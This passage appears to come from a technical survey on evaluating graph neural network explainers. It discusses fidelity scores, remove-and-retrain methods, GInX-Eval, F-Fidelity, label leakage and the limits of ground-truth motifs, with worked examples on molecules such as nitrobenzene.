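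Even a valid replacement affects the model's prediction, so Fidelity+ depends on which replacements the generator produces. Suppose the nitrobenzene model gives a probability of "mutagenic" of 0.20 for toluene (a methyl group in place of the nitro group), 0.20 for phenol (a hydroxyl group) and 0.80 for aniline (an amino group). If the generator produces all three equally often, the average is 0.40 and Fidelity+ is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. If it produces aniline half the time, Fidelity+ falls to 0.40. If it always produces aniline, Fidelity+ is 0.10, although the model and the explanation haven't changed.

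The separate values are more useful than their average to a chemist choosing a substitute for the nitro group, because they show which change would help. An evaluator who wants a single score should publish the list of replacements with it. Using the same generator to replace an equally large group of unmarked atoms gives a baseline, since swapping any fragment of a molecule is likely to change the prediction somewhat.

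## Retraining or fine-tuning the model on masked graphs

Generators make masked molecules more like the training data. An evaluator can instead train the model on graphs with edges removed, so that molecules with missing bonds become familiar inputs. But the model that produces the score is then no longer exactly the model that the explainer explained.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced remove and retrain (ROAR) for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Applied to graphs, the procedure is:

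1. Train a model and run the explainer on every graph, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. Delete the highest-ranked share of edges, say 30%, from every graph.
3. Train a new model from a random start on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.

The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for other shares and other explainers. A large fall in accuracy means the deleted edges carried information the new model could not find elsewhere. Unfamiliar input is no longer a likely cause, because the new model trained on graphs with the same kind of damage. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular explainers did no better than random marking.

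The keep-and-retrain version deletes everything except the highest-ranked share. Accuracy should then stay high if the explainer is good.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that to do well under ROAR, an explainer must find every feature that helps predict the label, including features the original model never used, while keep-and-retrain only requires the marked features to be informative.

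ROAR's requirement is too strict, as the Mutagenicity molecules from Fang and colleagues show. In these molecules, a chlorine group always comes with an amino group. Suppose the original model uses only the amino group and the explainer correctly marks it. After the evaluator deletes the amino groups, a new model can learn to use the chlorine instead. Accuracy then falls less than it should, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

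### GInX-Eval

Amara and colleagues adapted the method to graphs as GInX-Eval. They don't start from scratch but continue training the existing model, for up to 200 passes through the reduced graphs. They do this separately for each share $t$ of deleted edges, from 0.1 upwards in steps of 0.1. The GInX score is the error rate of the fine-tuned model:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f_t(G_i \setminus S_i^t) = y_i\big)$$

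Here $S_i^t$ is the top share $t$ of the edges in test graph $i$, $f_t$ is the model after fine-tuning on training graphs reduced in the same way, and $y_i$ is the true label. A higher score means the deleted edges were more informative.

Amara and colleagues' GIN classified 90.7% of the MUTAG test molecules correctly, so its GInX score is already 0.09 before any bonds are deleted. On a balanced dataset with two classes, a model with no useful information is still right half the time, so the score can realistically rise only to about 0.5. GInX scores are therefore comparable only within one dataset and model.

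A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

Suppose deleting edges raises the error rate from 0.10 to 0.30 for two explainers. For the first, the whole rise occurs while the first 10% of edges are deleted, so EdgeRank is $1 \times 0.20 = 0.20$. For the second, it occurs between 40% and 50%, so EdgeRank is $0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.12$.

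Fine-tuning the GIN once took 24 seconds on BA-2Motifs and 159 seconds on Benzene. Ten levels on Benzene therefore take about 26 minutes for each explainer and random seed, plus the time to explain all 12,000 molecules. Because of this running time, Amara and colleagues propose GInX-Eval for validating other metrics and annotated explanations, not for routine use.

Fine-tuning fixes the problem seen with Inverse, under which accuracy now stayed level on both BA-HouseGrid and MUTAG. On BA-HouseGrid, accuracy fell sharply under Truth after 10% of the edges were removed, and began to fall sharply under Random after 20%.

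Other results are harder to interpret because Random lowered accuracy about as much as Truth on every dataset with a known explanation except Benzene. Amara and colleagues suggest that a random selection always includes a few of the true edges, and that losing them is enough to ruin the pattern. A calculation supports this for BA-2Motifs. If an evaluator deletes 30% of the edges at random, a five-edge cycle stays intact with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$ and a six-edge house with probability $0.7^6 \approx 0.12$. Random marking therefore damages more than 80% of the motifs without locating any of them.

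This matters for the paper's best-known claim, that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer are no better than Random. If the correct explanation is no better than Random either, failing to beat Random is weak evidence about an explainer's quality. The claim is also shaky for RCExplainer and PGExplainer, which Amara and colleagues later describe as performing well on the GInX score. Benzene is the dataset where the score can distinguish Truth from Random, and also the exception to the finding that Occlusion and the gradient-based methods score lowest.

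Some explainers did worse than Random, possibly because they mark edges close together. Deleting a compact patch leaves the rest of the graph intact, whereas random deletions spread damage across it. A retrained model may therefore lose less accuracy when the patch is deleted, even if the patch contains the edges the original model used.

GInX-Eval reverses part of the earlier ranking by plain fidelity. GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer, GSAT (a model that learns to select edges as part of its training) and D4Explainer score about as well as Random and Truth, and better than the gradient-based methods. Grad-CAM had scored well above GNNExplainer on Fidelity+ in the survey's benchmark on BBBP.

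Amara and colleagues got these results by deleting edges. When they instead set edge weights to zero, which in their layers doesn't remove the edge's influence, the drops in accuracy were on the order of 0.01 rather than 0.1. The difference between the two methods on MUTAG is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives the drop under deletion as 28% in one place and 0.18 in another.

### What a model can learn from the damage

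A model trained on masked graphs can also learn from the masking if the pattern of removal differs between classes, because the pattern then leaks the label. Zheng and colleagues credit this objection to Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), who raised it against ROAR in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

Leakage is possible because the explainer has access to the model's prediction. A worthless explainer could mark one ring bond whenever the model predicts "mutagenic" and one bond at the end of a chain whenever it predicts "safe", regardless of what the model uses. In a keep-and-retrain test, the new model receives only the marked bond for each molecule and has to learn only which kind of bond goes with which class. It can match the original model's accuracy, which makes the explainer look perfect.

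Under remove-and-retrain, leakage has the opposite effect and can make even a good explainer look bad. The retrained model can tell the classes apart by the kind of substructure missing from the molecule, so its accuracy stays high.

Cai and colleagues identify a form of leakage they call the Sign issue. Many explainers give positive scores to features that support the predicted class and negative scores to features that count against it. ROAR deletes the features with the highest scores and so leaves those with negative scores. Suppose 100 molecules in a dataset contain an acid group, 80 of them safe and 20 mutagenic, and the model treats the group as evidence of safety. An accurate explainer gives the group a high positive score in the safe molecules and a negative score in the mutagenic ones. ROAR then deletes it from the 80 safe molecules and leaves it in the 20 mutagenic ones. Among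 molecules with an acid group, the share that are mutagenic rises from 20% to 100%, so the new model can use the group as a perfect marker of mutagenicity.

Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that two classes share. They also show that a feature can have a negative score even if it supports the predicted class. Suppose a model has three classes with equal logits of 0, and a feature adds 0.5 to the first, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. The probability of the first class falls from 0.33 to 0.16 because the second logit rises more than the first. An explainer that explains probabilities will therefore give the feature a negative score for the first class.

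Nodes can leak information too. In *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) deleted nearly all the edges but kept the isolated nodes. A retrained GCN was still fairly accurate on MUTAG and on ENZYME, a set of protein structures in six classes. A molecule's list of elements is evidence about its class even if no two atoms are connected. The paper's text almost certainly swaps the two datasets' accuracies, since it gives 17% for MUTAG without the isolated nodes, which is far below chance for two classes but is what guessing among six gives. With the datasets switched back, dropping the isolated nodes lowered accuracy from 85% to 65% on MUTAG and from 65% to 17% on ENZYME.

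Rezaei and colleagues recommend dropping isolated nodes for this reason. Dropping them made little difference on Reddit-Binary and a synthetic dataset, neither of which had informative node features.

### Training on fragments, testing on whole graphs

Rezaei and colleagues made another change to limit leakage, training a new model from random initialization on masked graphs but testing it on the original graphs. The worthless explainer above would fail this test, because a model trained to classify single bonds learns nothing useful about whole molecules. Every level of masking also uses the same test set, which makes accuracies at different levels easier to compare.

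RoMie trains a model on the edges the explainer ranks highest. If the explainer is good, the model should reach the original accuracy with few edges. RoLie trains on the lowest-ranked edges, which should be uninformative if the explainer is good. If a model does well after training on the lowest-ranked 30% of edges, the explainer has missed information that predicts the label.

Testing on whole graphs reintroduces a distribution shift, because the model was trained on fragments. Rezaei and colleagues accept this and draw conclusions only from successes. If the model generalises to whole graphs, the edges it trained on must have been predictive. If it doesn't, the cause could be the explanation, the shift, a failed optimisation or the architecture, so a failure is inconclusive. This rule is sensible, but it weakens RoLie, where a good explainer is supposed to make the retrained model fail.

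They tested Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, along with random marking, on two synthetic datasets, MUTAG, ENZYME and Reddit-Binary, using GINs and GCNs. The results depended heavily on the setting:

- PGExplainer marked both the house and the cycle for a GCN on BA-2Motifs, but missed one of them for a GIN. On BA-3Motifs, which adds a triangle as a third class, it did about as well as random marking.
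- Grad-CAM marked only one of the two motifs for the GCN. It did well in RoMie anyway, because recognising one motif is enough to separate two classes, but the other motif was left among the lowest-ranked edges and gave it a bad result in RoLie. For the GIN it marked both.
- GNNExplainer performed like random marking in most experiments.
- SubgraphX searches afresh for each size, so its larger explanations don't always contain its smaller ones, and its accuracy curves jump.

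An explainer could also beat another when keeping 30% of the edges but lose to it when keeping 70%. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that retraining can't serve as a general benchmark. They recommend using it to choose an explainer when the network, dataset and explanation size are fixed beforehand.

The disagreement with GInX-Eval supports their caution. Amara and colleagues list GNNExplainer among the best choices and Grad-CAM among the worst, whereas Rezaei and colleagues find Grad-CAM relatively stable and GNNExplainer close to random. The results conflict less than this suggests, because GNNExplainer also performed about the same as Random in GInX-Eval. The two teams also used different versions of retraining and of the MUTAG dataset (2,951 molecules and 188). Anyone who reports that an explainer "passed a retraining test" should therefore say which test.

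### Updating only the classifier

Cai and colleagues try to adapt the model while changing less of it. Their method, keep and fine-tune (KAFT), keeps the highest-scoring features instead of deleting them and continues training the existing model on the masked inputs. The most restricted version, KAFT-C, freezes all the hidden layers and adjusts only the final classification layer. The frozen layers still extract the same features as in the original model, and the final layer learns how to weigh them when much of the input is missing.

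KAFT-C used a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training passes, and ran about 100 times faster than full keep-and-retrain. A companion test, |RAFT-C|, addresses the Sign issue by deleting the features with the largest absolute scores. Like KAFT-C, it adjusts only the final layer.

Cai and colleagues compared three gradient-based explainers on three small image datasets, with 90% of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, all three did worse than random marking, and Integrated Gradients ranked first on one dataset and last on another. Under the keep versions, Integrated Gradients always ranked first. They regard this as evidence for their method, because Integrated Gradients has the strongest theoretical basis of the three.

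That argument is partly circular, since it validates the test with a method that was expected to win. The evaluation also filled in removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may give Integrated Gradients the kind of advantage that Di Mauro and colleagues found for matching interventions on graphs. When Integrated Gradients did no better than random marking on SwinT, a larger image model, Cai and colleagues looked for the fault in the explainer, whereas its failure under ROAR had counted against the test. They give plausible reasons for the SwinT result. For example, Integrated Gradients gives both inputs of $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ a score of 0 at the point (1, 1), because their effects cancel along the path from (0, 0). But the experiments don't establish whether the explainer or the test was at fault.

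Adapting only the classifier has also reached GNNs. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, the researchers study models with a built-in explainer, which weights the edges first and then predicts from the weighted graph. If such a model receives its own explanation as input, it may weight the edges differently the second time. The researchers lower the weight of edges whose scores change between the two passes:

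$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's weights on the two passes, and $\eta$ sets how strongly to penalise a change between them. When $\eta = 1$, an edge with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 gets a weight of 0.48, while an edge that stays at 0.8 keeps that weight.

The new weights shift the input to the classifier, which makes accuracy on validation graphs a less reliable guide for choosing $\eta$. The researchers therefore freeze the explainer and the layers that compute the atom vectors, and train only the classifier on the new explanations for 10 passes. They report that accuracy then improved in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, although GSAT on BA-2Motifs was already at 100%.

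The adaptation did not steady the fidelity scores in the same way. Their Fidelity− is the percentage of predictions that change when the model receives only the explanation. After adaptation, it improved from 4.90% to 3.79% for one model on Benzene but worsened from 1.28% to 1.59% for another on Mutagenicity. The differences are small, and the researchers attribute the mixed results to distribution shift and to the metric's bias towards large explanations. Adapting the classifier can't correct for this bias. On Mutagenicity, for instance, a model based on GAT had a Fidelity− of only 0.37%, but its average edge weight was 0.89, so its explanation was most of the molecule.

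They also expect Fidelity+ to be affected more than Fidelity− in these models, because the layers that compute the atom vectors process explanation subgraphs during training but never their complements. In an ordinary GNN, which trains on neither, Fidelity− is usually affected more.

### Fine-tuning once on random masks: F-Fidelity

ROAR and its variants train on masks that depend on the explainer, which is what makes leakage possible. Zheng and colleagues remove the dependence in F-Fidelity by fine-tuning a copy of the model on random masks. For a graph $G$ with true label $y$, the training loss is

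$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(G \setminus R_\beta),\, y\big)\big]$$

where $R_\beta$ is a random set of up to a share $\beta$ of the graph's edges and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The masks are equally likely for every class, so the model has no chance to learn a link between the pattern of removal and the label. One fine-tuning also serves every explainer. To compare five explainers at nine levels of masking, ROAR needs 45 training runs, and F-Fidelity needs one.

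The evaluator then computes robust fidelity on the fine-tuned copy, but never removes more than the share $\beta$ that the copy has trained on. With $n$ edges in the graph and $s$ in the explanation, the removal rates are

$$\alpha^+ = \min\Big(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big) \qquad \alpha^- = \min\Big(\alpha^-_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\Big)$$

where $\alpha^+_{\text{orig}}$ and $\alpha^-_{\text{orig}}$ are the rates the evaluator asked for. Both rates are shares to remove.

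Suppose an explanation marks 2 of nitrobenzene's 9 bonds, $\beta = 0.2$, and both requested rates are 0.5. The copy has trained on graphs that lost up to $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$ bonds. The limit for Fidelity+ is $1.8/2 = 0.9$, so the rate stays at 0.5. The limit for Fidelity− is $1.8/7 \approx 0.257$, so the rate falls to 0.257. Without the cap, the evaluator would remove 3.5 of the 7 unmarked bonds on average, about twice the training maximum.

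Bonds come in whole numbers, and Zheng and colleagues round down for Fidelity+ and up for Fidelity−. The evaluator therefore removes 1 of the 2 marked bonds and 2 of the 7 others. If the fine-tuned copy gave the same probabilities as the invented model, the scores would be:

| Explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|
| two N–O bonds | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| two ring bonds | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The nitro group scores better on both, as it did under robust fidelity, and the differences are larger. These scores use probabilities. The published definition counts changes in the predicted class and would give 0 in every case here.

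Small molecules cause the same rounding problem here as in robust fidelity. The default $\beta = 0.1$ allows 0.9 bonds to be removed from nitrobenzene, which rounds down to zero, so Fidelity+ is 0 for every explanation.

#### Results on images

Zheng and colleagues tested ROAR and F-Fidelity with the same noise test as plain and robust fidelity, in which the ideal correlation for Fidelity+ is −1. The results below are for a standard image network on CIFAR-100. "Overall" uses the area under each explanation's curve across sizes, and "by size" averages the correlations at each size.

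| Metric | Grad-CAM, overall | Grad-CAM, by size | SmoothGrad-Squared, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain fidelity | 0.81 | 0.57 | −0.68 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.76 | −0.66 |
| robust fidelity | 0.20 | 0.09 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −0.71 | −1.00 |

With Grad-CAM explanations, ROAR almost always ranked the noisiest explanations as the best. Zheng and colleagues suggest leakage and trouble in retraining as causes. The shape of the removed region may also matter. Grad-CAM marks one compact area, while noise scatters the removed pixels over the whole image, and scattered removal may harm a retrained classifier more than a single hole does. The same effect may explain why some explainers scored below Random in GInX-Eval.

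F-Fidelity was the only metric with the right sign for Grad-CAM, although −0.60 still leaves several of the six versions out of order. Elsewhere its lead over robust fidelity was small or absent, and the two tied at −1.00 on Tiny-ImageNet with both explainers. The metrics hardly differed on Fidelity− for images, because even plain fidelity got the ideal value of 1.00 overall.

Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy the original model loses when small parts of its input are missing. Zheng and colleagues measured this by masking a small random share of each input. On CIFAR-100, masking a tenth of the input reduced the original model's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73.0%. Text classifiers lost much less accuracy, and plain fidelity already worked well for most of them. An evaluator can run the same check on a GNN in minutes by deleting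 5% and 10% of the bonds at random.

#### What is missing for graphs

F-Fidelity grew out of a metric for GNNs, but Zheng and colleagues tested it on images, time series and text, not on graphs. Its advantage may not carry over to graphs, because deleting a few edges can change a graph's class. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat with a tenth of its pixels missing, but in BA-2Motifs, deleting a single edge can turn a house into a cycle. With about 25 edges per graph and $\beta = 0.1$, fine-tuning would delete 2 edges at a time, and about 6% of the house graphs would then contain an intact cycle but keep the label "house".

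Molecules pose a similar problem. If fine-tuning deletes 3 of a molecule's 30 bonds, the chance of deleting at least one of the two N–O bonds in a nitro group is about 19%. The damaged molecules keep the label "mutagenic", so the copy learns to predict "mutagenic" from a broken nitro group. The correct explanation then gets a lower Fidelity+, because removing those bonds changes the copy's prediction less. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the problem, but only by removing fewer bonds.

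Zheng and colleagues also prove that F-Fidelity can reveal the right explanation size under the idealised assumptions that the input's features fall into tiers of importance and the explainer ranks them perfectly. Fidelity+ then rises until the explanation covers the whole top tier and later falls, so its peak suggests the tier's size. But if $\beta n/\alpha^+_{\text{orig}}$ is larger than the tier, the fall is guaranteed only from that many features onward. For a molecule with 30 bonds and the default settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and a requested rate of 0.5), that is 6 bonds, so the theorem isn't enough to identify a nitro group of 2 bonds.

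### Is it still the same model?

The main objection to all these methods is that a retrained model is a different model. If the new model reaches its predictions in another way, its accuracy on masked graphs shows how much information the marked edges contain, but not whether the original model relied on them.

Rezaei and colleagues took Grad-CAM's explanations of a GIN on BA-2Motifs and trained a new GIN and a new GCN on the marked edges. With 30% of the edges kept, the GCN was much more accurate. Both models trained on the same edges and data, so the score depended on the architecture being trained. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the GCN used features that the GIN being explained did not.

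The objection is strongest against ROAR, which discards the original parameters. The usual reply is to change the model less:

| Method | Masks used in training | What training changes | Graphs or inputs used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | from the explainer | everything, from a random start | masked |
| RoMie and RoLie | from the explainer | everything, from a random start | whole |
| GInX-Eval | from the explainer | everything, from the trained model | masked |
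| KAFT-C | from the explainer | the final layer | masked |
| F-Fidelity | random | everything, from the trained model | lightly masked |

KAFT-C's parameters stay closest to the original model's, but its new final layer can still give weight to hidden features that the original final layer ignored. For example, the frozen layers might detect both a nitro group and a chlorine atom, while the original final layer uses only the nitro group. If an explainer wrongly marks the chlorine as important, adjusting the final layer may be enough to make the chlorine look informative.

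Zheng and colleagues defend F-Fidelity by arguing that random masking smooths a model's response to small changes without altering how it separates the classes. They liken it to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On CIFAR-100, their network classified 73.2% of unmasked images correctly before fine-tuning and 73.1% after. Accuracy changed more for other models, falling from 50.3% to 46.9% for an image transformer and rising from 82.2% to 86.4% for a model that detects faults in boilers.

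Equal accuracy is also weak evidence of equal behaviour, because two models that are each right on 73% of images could disagree on as many as 54%. Agreement between the copy's predictions and the original's is a better test, and Zheng and colleagues report that it was high on unmasked images. They also found that a larger $\beta$ made the copy more robust to missing pixels but made it agree less often with the original.

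Even if a fine-tuned model agrees with the original on every whole input, the two may follow different rules. Rules A and B from the first section, for example, agree on every molecule in the training distribution, although only one requires a ring. Fine-tuning could switch a model from one rule to the other without changing any prediction on real molecules, and the explanations would then deserve different scores.

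However, the original model's output on a heavily masked graph is also an unreliable guide to what the model uses. An evaluator has to choose between a fixed model on unfamiliar input and a slightly changed model on familiar input. Using the changed model is reasonable when the original loses much of its accuracy after a few random deletions, provided that the fine-tuned copy still agrees with the original on nearly all whole molecules. If the original stays accurate after random deletions, robust fidelity avoids the objection because it leaves the model unchanged. An evaluator who does fine-tune should publish the rate of agreement on whole molecules along with the score, and also run the explainer on the copy. If the explainer marks different bonds on the copy, fine-tuning may have changed what the model relies on, although an unstable explainer could produce the same result.

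## Checking the metric itself

Each correction to plain fidelity comes with some evidence that the new score is better. For that, researchers need explanations whose quality they know before they apply the metric. Fang and colleagues used annotated motifs, while Zheng and colleagues damaged correct explanations by known amounts and checked whether the score ranked them in order of damage.

### What the damage test assumes

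The damage test assumes that the model uses the annotated motif. Suppose a GNN follows rule B from the first section, which requires both a nitro group and a ring, while the annotation lists only the nitro group. Adding ring bonds to the annotated explanation moves it further from the annotation but closer to what the model uses. A good faithfulness metric should give the new explanation a better score, but the test would count that as a failure of the metric.

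The damage test also assumes that more damage always makes an explanation worse. If a molecule has two nitro groups and the model needs only one, an explanation that contains both can lose one and remain just as sufficient. Adding irrelevant bonds makes an explanation longer but no less sufficient, and the damage test on graphs did not settle whether a score penalises the extra bonds.

### The case against ground truth

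Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that a planted motif is often the wrong answer key. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists the pitfalls they named:

- Bias terms. A GNN can output one class by default and switch to the other only when it detects a motif. The default class then has no motif for an explainer to find.
- Redundant evidence. If part of a motif is enough for the correct output, an explainer that marks only that part is right about the model but loses points.
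- Trivial explanations. Marking a node's nearest neighbours, or the nodes with the highest PageRank (a measure of how central a node is), can match the motif without any access to the model.
- Weak models. If the GNN performs poorly, an explainer may miss the motif because the GNN never learned it.

Later work found the first two in trained models. *DT+GNN* (2022) introduces a GNN built from decision trees, so that people can read the rules it has learned. Trained to tell house graphs from cycle graphs, it learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". For the cycle graphs, which are half of the data, marking the cycle is therefore the wrong explanation, even though it matches the ground truth. Rezaei and colleagues found that Grad-CAM marked only one of the two motifs for their GCN, which may have been an accurate explanation of that model.

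On Tree-Cycles, the same model recognised a cycle node by checking whether its neighbours have two edges. This takes two layers, so nothing more than two steps away can affect the prediction. In a six-node cycle, the opposite node is three steps away, so an explanation that marks the whole cycle includes a node that can't affect the prediction.

*DT+GNN* also rejects the nitro group as the correct explanation for MUTAG, because every graph in the dataset has one. This holds for the small 1991 collection of nitro compounds, but not for the larger sets of several thousand molecules that other papers call MUTAG.

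A planted motif can mislead even when the model is accurate. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates graphs that a trained GNN assigns to a given class. For some classes the generated graphs didn't match the planted motif, so the researchers suspected that the GNN relied on partly correct features. They then built eight misleading motifs, and the GNN wrongly assigned a large share of the graphs containing them to the class "House-X".

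An explainer can also hide a model's bias by returning the motif. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes training one clean GNN and one deliberately biased GNN on a dataset called MixMotif. PGExplainer returned much the same motif for both. It did well against the ground truth both times, but its explanation of the biased GNN concealed the bias that a user would want to find.

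Faber and colleagues still see a use for ground truth. They propose three synthetic datasets designed to avoid these pitfalls, which their code calls infection, community and saturation. A planted motif is a fair reference when the model must use all of it to succeed and someone has checked that it does.

### The same explanation under two metrics

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, take a different route and study the metrics without an answer key. They write the existing scores in one form:

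$$\text{Suf}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_S}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big] \qquad \text{Nec}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big]$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. The distribution $p_S$ covers altered graphs that still contain the explanation, and $p_C$ covers altered graphs that still contain the complement. Plain Fidelity− uses a single altered graph, the explanation alone, while robust Fidelity− uses many graphs, each missing a few edges.

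For some models and graphs, changing the distribution of perturbed graphs can provably move the score across its whole range. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 for any molecule with at least 20 bonds and 0 otherwise, and an explainer marks 6 bonds as important in a molecule with 30. Keeping only those 6 changes the output from 1 to 0, so plain Fidelity− is 1, the worst score. Randomly deleting about a tenth of the other 24 bonds almost never leaves fewer than 20, so robust Fidelity− is almost 0, the best score.

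Their experiment shows smaller differences. They scored the built-in explanations of three models on Motif2, a synthetic dataset, using normalised sufficiency (higher is better). When the altered graphs could include parts of other graphs, LECI scored 81 and GSAT scored 78. When the evaluator only deleted random edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. Scores varied by 1 to 3 points between training seeds, so this reversal could be noise. The proof establishes that metrics can disagree completely, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do.

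### Edges that make no difference

Azzolin and colleagues fill the gap in the damage test with the second result in their 2025 paper, a proof that neither Fidelity+ nor robust Fidelity+ depends on how many truly irrelevant edges an explanation contains.

Suppose a one-layer GNN classifies node $u_1$ at the end of a long chain. Only the edge from its neighbour $u_2$ can affect the prediction. One explainer marks that edge and another marks the whole chain. Deleting either explanation leaves $u_1$ without messages, so both get the same Fidelity+. Robust Fidelity+ deletes each marked edge with the same probability, say 0.1, so the important edge disappears in a tenth of the draws on average, however many other edges the explainer marked. The two explanations therefore have the same expected score on this metric too.

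Their remedy is to delete a fixed number $b$ of randomly chosen edges from the explanation. If $b = 1$, the important edge is always deleted when it is the only one marked, but only one time in ten when the explanation has ten edges. The number $b$ must not depend on the size of the explanation, because larger explanations would then lose more edges and the penalty would disappear. It shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph either. Suppose an explanation has two edges, only one of which matters, and $b$ is 10% of the graph's edge count. One marked edge is deleted if the graph has 10 edges and both if it has 20, so the chance of deleting the important edge rises from one half to 1 although the explanation is the same. They therefore set $b$ as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

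The invented nitrobenzene model from earlier sections shows the effect, with $b = 1$:

| Explanation | Robust Fidelity+ | Average drop after deleting one marked bond |
|---|---|---|
| two N–O bonds | 0.0215 | 0.100 |
| two N–O bonds and the C–N bond | 0.0235 | 0.073 |
| the whole molecule | 0.0355 | 0.038 |

Padding an explanation with extra edges raises robust Fidelity+, as before, but lowers the fixed-number score. Azzolin and colleagues compared GSAT explanations of different sizes on Motif2. When the explanations kept the top 90% of edges instead of the top 30%, robust Fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21, while their fixed-number score fell from 54 to 34.

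The remedy fails if $b$ is too large. They set $b$ to 30% of the average graph size, which is 9 for molecules with 30 bonds. An explanation with 6 bonds would then lose all of them, and the score would be plain Fidelity+.

They also question whether a perfect score is worth having. If a GNN is injective, meaning that it always gives different graphs different internal vectors, as GIN's design aims to ensure, then any change to the graph changes the output at least slightly. The only perfectly faithful explanation is therefore the whole graph, whatever the model has learned. Useful explanations have to be small and only approximately faithful, and a metric has to handle both requirements.

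### Explanations that encode the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues then built explanations that they knew to be bad. They worked with self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor selects part of the graph and a classifier predicts from that part. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026), they prove that several such models can reach the best possible accuracy while selecting nodes unrelated to the label.

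Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and to class 0 otherwise. Every graph also has one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the green node for class 0 and the violet node for class 1, so the classifier only needs the selected node's colour. The model classifies every graph correctly, but the user sees a green or violet node as the explanation and never learns that the red and blue nodes determine the class.

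Suppose a graph has 6 red and 5 blue nodes, so the explanation is the green node.

| Test | What happens | Verdict on the green node |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− (keep only the green node) | 0 red and 0 blue count as a tie, so the extractor selects green again | sufficient |
| Robust Fidelity− (delete random edges elsewhere) | the counts don't change | sufficient |
| Fidelity+ (remove the green node) | the classifier receives neither colour and outputs 0.5 | necessary |
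| Delete two red nodes | blue now leads by 5 to 4, so the extractor selects violet | not sufficient |

An explanation that tells the user nothing passes the first three tests. The choice of node leaks the label, as the worthless explainer's choice of bond did in the previous section, but here the model learns to infer the label from that choice during its ordinary training.

To find out how often metrics miss such explanations, Azzolin and colleagues trained three architectures (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) with an extra loss term that pushed the extractor towards uninformative nodes chosen in advance. The chosen nodes were the coloured nodes described above, background pixels in MNIST-sp, punctuation in a set of film reviews, and uninformative atoms in MUTAG. Accuracy barely fell. On MUTAG, GSAT scored 79.6% with planted explanations and 80.6% without, and its explanations matched the planted ones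 with an F1 score of 95.0%.

They then use each metric to accept or reject the explanations. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if any of up to 50 permitted changes outside it alters the predicted class. A necessity metric rejects it if some permitted change to the explanation leaves the class the same. All the explanations are bad, so a metric should reject as many as possible. The figures below are percentages averaged over the three architectures.

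| Metric | Coloured nodes | MNIST-sp | MUTAG | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− | 19 | 82 | 50 | 36 |
| Fidelity+ | 21 | 50 | 5 | 24 |
| Robust Fidelity− | 6 | 99 | 72 | 8 |
| Robust Fidelity+ | – | 68 | 63 | – |
| Swapping the complement with another graph's | 2 | 99 | 99 | 11 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48 | 100 | 96 | 55 |

The dashes mark datasets where the explanations had no edges to delete. On MUTAG, Fidelity+ rejected only 5% of the explanations, so removing the planted atoms changed the predicted class in about 95% of the molecules. The class-counting Fidelity+ would therefore be nearly perfect for these models, even though the explanations do not explain their predictions.

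The last row is their proposed remedy, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

$$\text{EST}(S) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

The evaluator keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the original graph, and records the largest change in output. The altered graphs can lack nodes, edges or both, so an explanation can't pass just because only one kind of change was tested. There are too many of these graphs to test them all, so the evaluator samples some. With more samples, EST's rejection rate in a separate test rose to about 65%, while other metrics either didn't improve or levelled off at about 17%.

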